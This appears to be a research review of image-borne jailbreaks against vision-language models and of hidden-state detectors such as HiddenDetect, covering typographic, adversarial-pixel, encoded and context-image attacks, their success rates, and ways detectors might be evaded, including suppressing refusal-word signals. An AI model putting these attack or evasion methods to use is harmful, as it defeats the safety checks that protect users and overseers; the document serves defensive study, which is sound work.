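# Detecting image-borne jailbreaks from the hidden states of vision-language models

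## Image-borne jailbreaks and how a detector is scored

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. A user can give it a photograph, chart or screenshot with a question, and it answers in text. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. In an image-borne jailbreak, the image helps get the model to answer. It may contain the request itself, a disturbance that makes the model less likely to refuse, or context that makes the request look legitimate.

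One defence tries to catch these inputs before the model starts to respond. As the model processes an input, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which a detector can turn into a score for how suspicious the input looks. This only works if activations differ between safe and unsafe inputs. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *HiddenDetect* that they do, both for plain text and for prompts with images.

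### From picture to first word

When a user uploads a photo of an open fridge and asks what to cook, the photo first goes to an image encoder, a separate neural network that divides it into small patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The language model can't use these vectors directly because the encoder represents information in its own way, so a projection layer converts them into the kind of vectors the language model uses for text. The converted vectors, often several hundred, then join the vectors for the question's tokens (words or pieces of words) in a single sequence.

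The row passes through a stack of transformer layers, a few dozen in a small model. Each layer updates every vector in the row by mixing in information from the positions before it. A token's hidden state is its vector after a given layer. Because information only moves forward along the row, the hidden state for a patch of fridge cannot reflect a question that comes after it. Only the final input position can draw on the whole picture and all the text. After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state at this position to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and it picks its first output word from those scores. That word might be "You" at the start of a recipe, or "Sorry", which usually begins a refusal.

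So the last-token state is the natural place for a detector to read. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) writes the quantity as

$$f(x) = H^{(l^*)}(x)_{\text{last}}$$

where $x$ is the input, $l^*$ is a layer that the detector's designer has chosen, and $H$ stands for the hidden states after that layer. The result might be a list of 4,096 numbers. In that paper's experiments the last token worked better than an average over all tokens, and better than the last five together. It is also cheap to read, since the model has to compute this state anyway in order to answer, and a detector that finds something wrong can stop the model before it generates anything. The catch is access. Someone who reaches a model only through a company's interface never sees its hidden states, so this kind of detector is for whoever runs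 the model.

### What the attacks change

*OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a toolbox that covers 13 attacks and 15 defences, gives the usual explanation for why images can help a jailbreak succeed: developers do most of their safety training on text, while image vectors enter the language model through the projection layer. A request that the model has learned to refuse as text may look unfamiliar when it arrives as an image.

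The simplest attacks are typographic attacks, which write the harmful request as text inside the image. The standard example is FigStep, which Gong and colleagues published in 2023. Its picture shows the request in words, while the typed prompt contains little that a text filter would flag. MM-SafetyBench, a test set from Liu and colleagues, uses pictures that match the topic of a harmful question. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark for safety filters, lists two forms of MM-SafetyBench images, typographic ones and ones generated by a diffusion model, and some items combine the two. A generated picture without text is not strictly typographic, but most papers treat the whole set as one attack, which Jia and colleagues list as QR-Attack.

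An adversarial image contains no message that a person could read. The attacker starts from some picture and alters its pixels until the model complies. Jia and colleagues write the search as

$$I' = \arg\min_{I' \in B} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(y_i \mid I', T)$$

Here $T$ is the typed text, $y_1$ to $y_m$ are harmful outputs the attacker wants, and $B$ is the set of permitted alterations. Among the permitted images, the attacker looks for the one that makes those outputs most probable. Doing this efficiently requires gradients, which show how to change each pixel to raise the probability, and computing gradients requires the model's weights. Qi and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2023, listed in later tables as VAJM or visual-adv. UMK, from 2024, optimises the image and a piece of text together. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks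 in Large Vision-Language Models*, call that text a prefix, while Jia and colleagues call it a suffix.

Cross-modal attacks split or encode the request so that neither the image nor the typed text shows it plainly. MML uses a kind of encryption, in which the model must use the text to decode something in the image before the request becomes readable. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar, 2026) tests the variants MML-WR, which spreads the harmful intent over image and text, and MML-MR, which adds mirrored writing. JOOD transforms the input into a form unlike anything in the model's safety training. HADES combines a purpose-built image with an optimised perturbation, so it belongs partly with the adversarial images.

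These groupings are loose. Jia and colleagues group HADES with FigStep, while Liang and colleagues put MML, JOOD and HADES together under "prompt manipulation". For a detector, the most important difference is probably in the pixels. An adversarial image has unusual pixels, whereas a FigStep image is clean text on a background, much like a slide or a scanned letter, so a detector can identify it only by its meaning.

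### How often the attacks still work

Success rates vary enormously from model to model. These are the percentages that Jia and colleagues measured for three attacks that need no access to a model's weights:

| Model | FigStep | MML | JOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.2 | 15.3 | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.2 | 7.5 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.8 | 50.7 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 30.9 | 34.6 | 4.3 |
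| Gemma 3 27B | 28.3 | 54.7 | 26.7 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 51.3 | 22.7 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 44.5 | 0.3 | 15.9 |

MML probably succeeded only 0.3% of the time on DeepSeek-VL2 because the model could not solve the puzzle, and almost certainly not because of strong safety training. Its answers scored 1.19 out of 5 for how well they addressed the request, against 3.62 for Gemma 3. The adversarial images are harder to assess because Jia and colleagues tested them only on MiniGPT-4, which is now an old model. Visual-adv succeeded 47.9% of the time on it, and UMK 37.1%.

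Success rates also depend on what counts as success. Jia and colleagues require an answer that is harmful, on topic and reasonably detailed, and they attribute their low figures on MiniGPT-4 to the detail requirement. Liang and colleagues, by contrast, say UMK got answers to 96% of the unsafe questions in AdvBench, a 2024 figure that is now of historical interest. Sansoterra and colleagues are stricter still, counting only answers that a judge model rates 5 out of 5. By that standard, FigStep succeeded 28.0% of the time against the 4B version of Qwen3-VL and 4.2% of the time against the 8B version.

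Their figure for MML-WR on the 8B model shows how unreliable such numbers can be. One attempt per request succeeded 13.2% of the time, and at least one of three attempts succeeded 38.6% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 13.2% chance, at least one of three would succeed about 35% of the time, and repeated attempts on the same request normally help less than independent ones. The single-attempt figure is therefore probably too low, and an attacker can retry anyway.

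The evidence hardest to reconcile with the back-door explanation comes from *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *MMJailBench* combines 272 harmful aims with six styles of prompt and five kinds of context image, and delivers every instruction both as typed text and as text rendered in an image. Over 16 models, the typed version succeeded 50.7% of the time and the rendered version 40.6%. Misreading explains little of this gap, since the rates were still 50.9% and 42.3% when misunderstood inputs were excluded. Moving words into an image is therefore not a general way to jailbreak recent models. The effect also varies by model, as the choice between typed and rendered text changed the success rate by 50.5 points on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and by 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

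Images that added context did make attacks more successful in these tests. Harmful requests succeeded 34.8% of the time with no image and 47.7% with a picture of an authorisation document. A blank image gave 37.0% and random noise 35.5%, so most of the increase came from the picture's content. This kind of image-borne jailbreak has no hidden text, strange pixels or puzzle, and the standard tests for detectors mostly leave it out.

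Average attack success rates in that benchmark ranged from 2.2% for GPT-5 to 78.4% for GLM-4.6V. Newer models may well do better. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, though the claim is about jailbreaks in general rather than image-borne ones. Researchers who build hidden-state detectors need open weights, and the attacks in the table above generally work best on open models.

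### Ten inputs and a threshold

A detector gives each input a score, and someone has to decide how high a score is too high. That cut-off is the threshold. Suppose a detector has scored ten inputs, four attacks and six harmless ones:

- attacks: 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30
- harmless: 0.70, 0.55, 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10

With a threshold of 0.50, the detector flags three of the four attacks, so its detection rate is 75% and its miss rate is 25%. It also flags two of the six harmless inputs, so its false-alarm rate is 33%. Papers often call the detection rate the true-positive rate (TPR) and the false-alarm rate the false-positive rate (FPR). An attack that the model would have refused anyway still counts as an attack here, so the detection rate does not directly measure harm prevented.

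F1 squeezes performance at one threshold into a single number. It combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are attacks:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{detection rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{detection rate}}$$

Three of the five flagged inputs are attacks, which makes precision 60% and F1 0.67. Here is the same detector at three thresholds:

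| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 100% | 50% | 57% | 0.73 |
| 0.50 | 75% | 33% | 60% | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0.67 |

The setting with the highest F1 flags half of all harmless inputs, which hardly anyone would want in a product. The other two settings have the same F1, although one flags a third of harmless inputs and the other flags none. F1 also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless inputs. If each harmless input appeared ten times and the threshold stayed at 0.50, the detection and false-alarm rates would not change, but F1 would fall from 0.67 to 0.22.

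AUROC needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input. The toy set's four attacks and six harmless inputs form 24 pairs, and the attack scores higher in 20 of them: six each for the attacks at 0.90 and 0.80, five for the one at 0.60 and three for the one at 0.30. The AUROC is therefore 20/24, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the detector ranks attacks as safer than harmless inputs.

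Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, it includes many that nobody would use. Liang and colleagues provide a striking case. They tested a detector called MirrorCheck on VAJM images, with 400 attacks and 400 harmless inputs, on the LLaVA-1.6 model. Its AUROC was 0.93 and its F1 was 0.90, both of which sound good. But with the threshold set so that only 1% of harmless inputs raised an alarm, it caught 8.3% of the attacks. There is no contradiction here. An F1 of 0.90 on equal numbers requires a detection rate above 80%, so this detector catches most attacks only once it may also flag more than one harmless input in a hundred. (One in a hundred is four inputs out of 400, so the figure of 8.3% itself hangs on a handful of images.)

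To set the threshold for their F1 figures, Liang and colleagues scored roughly 200 harmless image questions from a dataset called MOAT and took the 90th percentile of the scores. This fixes the false-alarm rate at about 10% on MOAT but doesn't guarantee that rate on other harmless inputs. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* instead tunes the threshold on held-out harmless and jailbreak examples to maximize a weighted mix of F1 and balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless inputs that pass).

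### The detectors that serve as rivals

Four other detectors appear repeatedly in the comparisons. JailGuard makes several altered copies of an input, has the model answer each one, and treats strong disagreement among the answers as a sign of attack. CIDER denoises the image and measures how much its similarity to the typed text changes. MirrorCheck has the model caption the image, generates a new image from the caption, and compares it with the original. GradSafe computes gradients for selected safety-critical parameters of the model and checks whether they resemble the gradients that unsafe prompts produce.

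With eight copies per input, JailGuard took 15 to 21 seconds per decision in tests by Liang and colleagues, while GradSafe and CIDER each took roughly one second. GradSafe used more memory, however, and needed four GPUs on Qwen2.5-VL where the other methods ran on one.

A defence that works against one attack can be useless against another. On GPT-4o, Jia and colleagues found that JailGuard cut the success rate of CS-DJ, an attack that distracts the model with many sub-images, from 23.0% to 3.1%, and CIDER cut it to 3.2%. Against MML, the success rate was 56.6% with no defence, 56.1% with JailGuard and 55.5% with CIDER. CIDER probably fails here because an encoded message survives denoising. GradSafe's results vary even more. In tests by Liang and colleagues on LLaVA-1.6, it ranked MML attacks perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, but scored 0.06 on UMK, which means it usually rated the attacks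 as safer than harmless inputs. Reversing the score would fix the UMK result but ruin the MML one, and a defender does not know in advance which attack to expect.

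## How an added image moves a model's activations

Researchers measure a picture's effect inside a model by running the same request with and without the picture and taking the difference between the two last-token hidden states. In older open models, adding a picture tends to move the state of a harmful request towards the region where harmless text sits, and the model then refuses less often. A blank picture causes part of this shift. The rest seems to depend on what the picture shows, but some experiments also changed the wording of the request, which makes their results hard to interpret.

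### Measuring the shift

At a chosen layer, the shift is the last-token state with the image minus the last-token state for an equivalent text:

$$m = h(\text{image}, \text{prompt}) - h(\text{equivalent text})$$

The hard part is deciding which text-only prompt counts as equivalent. If the typed prompt is a complete request, the researcher can delete the picture. But if the prompt asks how to make "this product" and the picture shows a bomb, deleting the picture removes part of the request, so the researcher has to replace the picture with a caption.

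Much of the shift may have nothing to do with safety, since the picture also brings in colours, objects and so on. To pick out the part that might matter, researchers compute a safety direction from text alone:

$$d = \text{mean}\,h(\text{unsafe text}) - \text{mean}\,h(\text{safe text})$$

They then project the shift onto that direction, which gives the distance that the picture moved the input along the line from safe to unsafe:

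$$p = \frac{m \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

A negative $p$ means that the picture moved the input towards safe text.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. The average safe text sits at (0, 0) and the average unsafe text at (4, 3), so $d$ is (4, 3) and its length is 5. A harmful request in plain text sits at (3, 6). Its position along the safety direction is (3×4 + 6×3)/5 = 6, well past the halfway point of 2.5. With a picture, the same request sits at (−2, 6). The shift is (−5, 0), and its projection is

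$$p = \frac{(-5)\times 4 + 0 \times 3}{5} = -4$$

So the picture has moved the request from 6 to 2 along the safety direction, which is on the safe side of halfway. Subtracting the part of the shift that lies along $d$, (−3.2, −2.4), from (−2, 6) gives (1.2, 8.4), which returns the request to 6. The rest of the shift, (−1.8, 2.4), remains, so whatever else the picture contributed is kept.

Papers often report a cosine instead, which is $p$ divided by the length of $m$, here −0.8. A cosine near −1 means almost all of the shift points towards safe text, but it doesn't measure the shift's size. A shift of (−0.5, 0) has the same cosine and would barely move the request.

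### When the picture carries part of the request

In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) paired each of 160 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench with three images: a generated scene, an image of text, and a combination of the two. They compared these 480 inputs with harmless questions from LLaVA-Instruct, a training set for the LLaVA models. The typed prompts contained nothing harmful, so the text-only version needed a caption of the image, which the model under test wrote.

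They first trained a linear classifier, which draws one flat boundary through the activations, to tell safe inputs from unsafe ones. On LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, it was about 90% accurate on text, using the middle layers, but only about 65% accurate when trained and tested on inputs with pictures. A classifier trained on text and tested on inputs with pictures did slightly worse. It labeled about 95% of the safe inputs as safe, but also about 70% of the unsafe ones.

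The shift points the same way. Zou and colleagues draw their safety direction from unsafe to safe, so their signs are reversed here to match the definition above. The cosine was below −0.7 for the harmful inputs that the model answered and above −0.2 for those it refused. They report no distances, and the result is only a correlation because they sorted the inputs by outcome before measuring them.

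A better test is to remove the shift and see whether refusals return. The ShiftDC method does this by subtracting the part of the shift along the safety direction while the model is running, as in the example with two numbers. It worked best when the correction started from the middle layers. Starting from the first layer gave the worst results, and correcting only the last ten layers also left many attacks successful. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* also locates the problem in specific layers, where the hidden states for images and text don't line up well enough to trigger a refusal.

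The table shows the percentage of requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B did not refuse. Each number is a simple average of Zou and colleagues' results for the eight MM-SafetyBench categories with plainly harmful requests.

| Picture | No defence | Caption replaces picture | ShiftDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated scene | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| Image of text | 53 | 13 | 10 |
| Both | 53 | 19 | 10 |

The model complied with plain-text questions on the same topics 22% of the time, so the words in the pictures made it more compliant than text did, but the generated scenes did not. ShiftDC lowers the rates to about those for captions, or slightly below. This is roughly what we would expect, since the subtraction gives each input the same position along the safety direction as its captioned version.

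The overall averages look less impressive, falling from 69.3% to 39.7% for images of text. They include categories such as legal and financial advice, where the model answered nearly everything with or without an image.

This is decent evidence that the part of the shift along the safety direction affects refusals, but weaker evidence that adding an image is what makes a harmful request look safe. A caption states what the picture only shows, so the comparison changes how explicit the request is as well as its format. The safe and unsafe examples used to find the safety direction also come from different datasets, so the direction may partly reflect differences in topic or question style.

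### What a blank picture does

A blank picture has no content to misread, but it still adds many image vectors to the input sequence. If adding one changes how a model handles a request stated fully in the text, the presence of an image must be part of the cause.

*VLM-Guard* (2025) runs the simplest version of this test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using 100 harmful instructions, first as text alone and then with a blank image. Adding the image raised the attack success rate from 15% to 34%. When the instructions were wrapped in prompts designed to jailbreak a text model, the image raised the rate only from 42% to 46%.

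*VLM-Guard* finds a safety direction by subtracting the hidden states of 64 harmful and 64 harmless "how to" questions in pairs and keeping the few directions that account for most of the differences. In a two-dimensional plot, harmful and harmless questions are largely separate as text and much more mixed with the blank image, but the paper doesn't give a number for the size of the shift. The defence strengthens the harmful-looking component of any input that seems harmful. This reduced the attack success rate with a blank image to 6%. It also reduced the text-only rate from 15% to 4%, so the method does more than cancel the effect of the image, and the results don't establish how much the shift contributed to the higher success rate with an image.

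As a control, Zou and colleagues also added the blank picture to the captioned harmful requests. The activations again moved towards those for safe text, and the model complied with some of the requests. This comparison avoids the caption problem because the text stays the same.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) found in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* that the activations for inputs with images shift away from those for text-only inputs, which the underlying language model is optimised for. (This is a different team from the Liu group that made MM-SafetyBench.) That finding alone does not show whether the activations move towards those for safe text.

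Liu and colleagues' defence, CMRM, is designed to restore the safety a model loses when an image is added. It subtracts the whole shift that a blank or corrupted image causes, either averaged over a dataset or computed for each input, without trying to isolate a safety-related part. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the per-input version on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using harmful requests and generated scenes from the HADES dataset. Attack success fell only from 77.3% to 73.8%. The model's score on MM-Vet, a test of ordinary visual questions, fell from 32.1 to 15.3, which suggests that the subtraction also removed something the model needs to use pictures. CMRM was far better at stopping attacks on another model, ShareGPT4V-7B, but it also did large damage to that model's ordinary answers.

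LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and a blank image seems to have much less effect on recent models. In the MMJailBench tests described earlier, adding one raised the average success rate by only about two points. A few models may still be much more vulnerable than the average, but the mere presence of an image is probably no longer the main problem.

### What the picture shows

To isolate the effect of a picture's content, an experiment has to keep the typed request fixed and change only the picture. Wei and colleagues did this with requests whose text was plainly harmful. In one experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B, they covered generated scenes with four levels of random noise, from light to complete. As the scene became more visible, the shift towards an answer grew and attacks succeeded more often. Every input included an image, so the presence of an image alone can't explain the trend.

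The second control used five generated pictures for each request and ranked them by how closely they matched its wording, as scored by CLIP, a model that compares images with text. Better matches produced larger shifts and more successful attacks. Each rank contained the same set of requests, so easier topics can't explain the difference. Together, the two controls are the best evidence that content matters, although both results come from one old model.

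Wei and colleagues compare these shifts with what they call the jailbreak direction, rather than with the safety direction. The jailbreak direction runs from the average refused harmful input to the average answered one, and they computed it for each model from 50 inputs of each kind. The cosine between the image's shift and this direction tended to be above 0.3 when the model answered a harmful request and below 0.1 for harmless inputs. The difference was clearest in the middle and deep layers.

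On LLaVA-1.5-7B with HADES pictures that combined a scene and text, removing this component cut attack success from 84.9% to 12.4%, while removing an equally large component along a random direction left it at 84.2%. Adding the component to harmful inputs that the model had refused turned 68% to 80% of them into successful attacks, depending on the strength, while adding a random direction converted at most 1.6%. These results are strong evidence that the component plays a causal role. The random control shows that the size of the edit doesn't explain the effect, but it doesn't show that only this direction would work, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to almost every other direction.

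Wei and colleagues disagree with Zou and colleagues about why the jailbreak works. According to the earlier paper, the image makes the model's activations for a harmful input resemble those for a safe one. According to the later paper, the harm is still readable in the activations, but the model doesn't refuse. If the later paper is right, a detector that measures harm could still work, but one that measures the beginnings of a refusal, as HiddenDetect does, might have a weaker signal.

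Evidence for the second view comes from linear classifiers, which almost perfectly separated harmless inputs, harmful inputs the model refused, and harmful inputs it answered, in the middle and deep layers of three models. The harmful and harmless inputs again came from different datasets, so this result may overstate how well the classifiers work. Wei and colleagues also note that many harmful answers contain safety warnings. I would put little weight on this if the count depends on phrases such as "please note that" and "always ensure that", which are on their keyword list but could also appear in ordinary instructions such as a recipe.

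Much of the disagreement may be due to differences in the inputs, and both accounts could be right about their own data. Zou and colleagues used prompts that were harmless without the picture, so the model had to infer the harm from the image. Wei and colleagues left the harm in the text, where a classifier can detect it much more easily.

The two papers also differ on how well ShiftDC works. When Wei and colleagues ran it on HADES pictures with a scene and text, attack success fell only from 84.9% to 72.9% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, but from 71.7% to 26.5% on ShareGPT4V-7B. These results call for some caution because ShiftDC is a rival to their own method. Still, the gap between the two models suggests that the safety direction explains more of the problem in some models than in others.

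Jailbreaks succeed less often on newer models, so there is less to explain. On the same kind of HADES input, they succeeded against Qwen3-VL-8B 2.4% of the time with no defence, and removing the jailbreak component lowered this to 0.9%.

### Whether optimised pixels add anything

An adversarial image might cause an additional shift, separate from the effects of adding any image and of what the image shows. Testing this would require comparing the same picture before and after optimisation, with the same typed request. None of these studies reports that comparison.

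Wei and colleagues come closest. One of their test sets combines the HADES scenes and text with images that an attacker optimised on LLaVA-1.5-7B. These inputs succeeded 76.1% of the time on that model, compared with 84.9% for the scenes and text alone. The optimised images therefore didn't visibly raise the success rate, perhaps because the scenes and text were already so effective. The combined inputs produced large shifts in the activations, but the scenes and text could account for those. The MML tests have a similar limitation, since the harmful request stayed in the typed prompt and the images no longer had to hide it.

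Wei and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could avoid the shift. They optimised a patch covering the top quarter of each of 100 pictures, with a penalty for shifts large enough to trigger their defence. The best version succeeded 14% of the time against the defended model, compared with 12% for a patch optimised without the defence in mind. This attacker had difficulty keeping the shift small while still getting an answer. The test covers one model and one type of patch, so a different attack might do better.

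### One direction or many

All these projections assume that a few directions capture what matters, which may be reasonable for the effect of an image's mere presence. *Two Birds, One Projection* (2026) measures the shift in activations caused by adding a blank dummy image and argues that it follows a few dominant directions across inputs.

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) examined ten models with 2 to 32 billion parameters and found that five linear directions could capture safety for text, but images needed at least 50. Adding any image may still have a fairly uniform effect, even if harmful pictures differ from harmless ones in many ways. In that case, a detector that relies on a single direction from text could miss much of what makes a picture harmful.

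## HiddenDetect, which scores hidden states against refusal words

HiddenDetect also reads hidden states along a single direction, but it takes that direction from the model's vocabulary instead of computing it from safe and unsafe inputs. A model that is about to refuse gives high scores to words like "sorry". Jiang and colleagues found that the scores of such words also rise in the intermediate layers when the model goes on to answer a harmful request. HiddenDetect adds up this signal over a range of layers and flags the input if the total is too high.

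### Building the refusal vector

Jiang and colleagues first built a list of refusal words. They gave the model harmful pairs of image and text, such as a picture of a weapon with a question about how to assemble it, and noted which refusal words came up most often in its replies. They then used the model's hidden states to expand the list. The unembedding matrix, which turns the final hidden state into token scores, can also score tokens from the hidden state at any earlier layer. For each harmful pair, they took the five highest-scoring tokens at every layer and added any refusal-related ones that were missing from the list. They stopped when new rounds added little.

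The finished list has 20 entries. Some express regret, such as "sorry", "sadly" and "unfortunately". More than half are words for danger or wrongdoing, such as "illegal", "criminal", "deadly" and "warning". One is the fragment "crim", and it's unclear why "Subject" is included. The paper gives no rule for what counts as refusal-related, so the choice was probably a matter of judgement.

This mixture means HiddenDetect measures more than the beginnings of a refusal. If Wei and colleagues are right that harm stays readable in the activations even when the refusal fails, words like "illegal" could still score highly when "sorry" no longer does. Testing the two groups of words separately would help settle this, but the HiddenDetect paper doesn't include such a test.

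The refusal vector $r$ has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for each listed token and a 0 for every other token. LLaVA-1.6-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so its refusal vector has 20 ones and 31,980 zeros.

### Scoring one layer

Let $h_l$ be the last-token state after layer $l$, and $W$ the unembedding matrix. The layer's score is the cosine between the token scores and the refusal vector:

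$$z_l = W h_l, \qquad F_l = \frac{z_l \cdot r}{\lVert z_l \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}$$

Since $r$ contains only ones and zeros, $z_l \cdot r$ is the sum of the refusal words' scores. Dividing by the length of $z_l$ keeps a layer from getting a high score only because its numbers are large.

Take a vocabulary of five words, "sorry", "illegal", "sure", "cake" and "the", of which the first two are refusal words. The refusal vector is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and its length is √2, or 1.41. Suppose that a harmful request gives these token scores in a model with three layers:

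| Layer | sorry | illegal | sure | cake | the | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.35 |

At layer 2, the refusal words' scores add up to 3 and the row's length is √(4+1+4) = 3, so the cosine is 3/(3 × 1.41) = 0.71. The refusal signal is strongest at this layer, but at layer 3 "sure" has the highest score, so the model starts its answer with "sure".

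Real cosines are much smaller, with example values from about −0.002 to 0.020 in the method's overview diagram. Their absolute size means little, because the cosine would be √(20/32,000), or 0.025, even if all 32,000 tokens had the same positive score. Only the comparison between inputs is informative, and the threshold has to be set separately for each model.

### Choosing the layers and adding them up

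Some layers separate harmful from harmless inputs better than others. To find them, Jiang and colleagues averaged the cosines over a few unsafe and a few safe examples and took the difference at each layer:

$$F'_l = \text{mean}\,F_l(\text{unsafe}) - \text{mean}\,F_l(\text{safe})$$

This gap tended to grow through the middle layers and shrink towards the end. Many of the unsafe examples got past the model's refusals, so the final layer is a poor place to recognise them. It therefore serves as the baseline, and a useful layer should have a larger gap. The chosen range runs from the first layer whose gap is larger than the final layer's to the last such layer. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, this was layers 16 to 29, out of 32 layers numbered from 0.

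Suppose the averages in the toy model are as follows:

| Layer | Unsafe average | Safe average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Layers 1 and 2 have larger gaps than layer 3, so the detector uses those two. It then adds up the cosines with the trapezoid rule, which gives the area under the line that joins them:

$$S = \sum_{l=s}^{e-1} \frac{F_l + F_{l+1}}{2}$$

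Here $s$ and $e$ are the first and last layers of the range. The rule is a sum in which the two end layers count half. The harmful request from the earlier table scores (0.24 + 0.71)/2, or about 0.47, while an average safe input scores (0.05 + 0.15)/2 = 0.10. With a threshold of 0.30, the detector flags the harmful request even though the model was about to comply.

HiddenDetect should add little computation. On LLaVA it needs 14 extra multiplications by the unembedding matrix, which by a rough count add well under 1% to the computation for processing a prompt with an image. Jiang and colleagues claim minimal overhead but report no timings.

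### What twelve examples decide

HiddenDetect involves no training in the usual sense. Apart from the word list, it uses labelled examples only to choose the range of layers, and it needs just six unsafe and six safe ones.

The unsafe examples are varied for such a small set. Two have a picture with a harmful phrase at the bottom and a typed request for the steps, much like the combined pictures in MM-SafetyBench. Another is a FigStep-style image of a numbered list about illegal surveillance, which the model has to fill in. The fourth is a request for a pornographic story about a magazine in a picture. The other two are text only. One is a request to manipulate medical records, presented as urgent, and the other is a role-play in which the model must play a chatbot without ethics. Four of the safe examples are ordinary questions about images, and the last two are requests for a birthday cake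 recipe and a description of a bunny in a field.

So the examples include the same kinds of attack that the detector is later tested on. FigStep therefore isn't an unknown attack for it, even though the detector was never fitted on thousands of FigStep images, as a trained classifier might be.

The safe examples seem to overlap with the test data too. The harmless inputs in the image tests come from *MM-Vet* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a set of 218 questions about 200 images. The first safe example, "What is x in the equation?", also appears in MM-Vet's instructions for grading answers. The third, "Can you give a short introduction to this painting?", appears among the MM-Vet questions in *VCode* (2025), a benchmark in which models redraw images as code. A handful of shared questions out of 218 can't have raised the results much directly, but the layers may suit MM-Vet's kind of question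 better than other harmless inputs, which is a larger concern.

### A later and weaker refusal signal

Jiang and colleagues also used the layer scores to study why jailbreaks work. They plotted the cosine at each layer for four kinds of harmful query: a direct text request, a direct request with a matching picture generated by Stable Diffusion, a text jailbreak, and a jailbreak with a generated picture.

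Both kinds of direct request had higher refusal scores than the jailbreaks at every layer. The jailbreaks' scores peaked later, near the end of the network, and latest for jailbreaks with generated pictures. The proposed explanation is that the model first has to combine the picture with the text and work out the actual request, which leaves fewer layers for recognising the harm. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly.

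The plot also suggests that adding a picture has little effect by itself. A direct request kept a strong refusal signal when paired with a matching picture, while an indirect request had a weak signal even as plain text. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from indirect wording, with the picture adding to the delay. This fits the caption problem in the work of Zou and colleagues.

The paper claims a "strong correlation" between the layer where the signal peaks and the attack success rate. Its only evidence is a plot of four curves, with no correlation coefficient, no success rate for each kind of query and no count of the queries behind each curve. Four curves can illustrate such a pattern without establishing how strong it is or whether it holds within one kind of attack.

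If the pattern is real, the most dangerous attacks would tend to have the lowest scores, making them harder to detect. The detector would also miss a late peak if it fell in LLaVA's last two layers, because the chosen range stops at layer 29. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial inputs may evade detection. They did not test an attack that optimises an image to suppress the refusal words, which someone with the word list and the model's weights could try.

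### Results on three models

The tests use LLaVA-1.6-7B, CogVLM-chat-v1.1 and Qwen-VL-Chat, all of them old models by now. These are the AUROCs for HiddenDetect:

| Attacks | Harmless inputs | LLaVA | CogVLM | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, text | XSTest's safe prompts | 0.868 | 0.834 | 0.762 |
| FigStep requests as text | Handmade questions | 0.976 | 0.962 | 0.866 |
| MM-SafetyBench images | MM-Vet | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.910 |
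| FigStep images | MM-Vet | 0.846 | 0.823 | 0.764 |

On LLaVA, the detector almost always scores MM-SafetyBench attacks above MM-Vet questions, but it scores a random MM-Vet question above a random FigStep image about 15% of the time. It detects the same FigStep requests much more easily as text. This is consistent with words inside an image producing a weaker refusal signal, although the text and image tests also use different harmless inputs.

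In the first preprint, Jiang and colleagues reported 0.997 for FigStep images and 0.846 for MM-SafetyBench. The published version kept the numbers but swapped the column headings. The published headings are probably right, because MM-SafetyBench also scores far higher than FigStep images in a separate experiment that appears in both versions.

HiddenDetect beat every rival on every test set. GradSafe came second throughout, with 0.889 on MM-SafetyBench and 0.760 on FigStep images for LLaVA. MirrorCheck and CIDER both need an image, yet the results table gives them scores on XSTest, which contains none. Jiang and colleagues say they used each method's default configuration, but that doesn't explain how these two could score a prompt without an image. HiddenDetect's lead over these two methods is therefore hard to interpret, at least on the text sets.

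### The harmless inputs

The harmless inputs in a test matter as much as the attacks. The test on FigStep requests given as text is fairly demanding, because half of the 300 safe questions Jiang and colleagues wrote copy FigStep's step-by-step format. The detector therefore can't identify an attack by its format alone. XSTest is harder still, since its safe prompts are meant to look dangerous (a typical one asks how to kill a process on a computer). The detector's AUROC on LLaVA was lower on XSTest, at 0.868.

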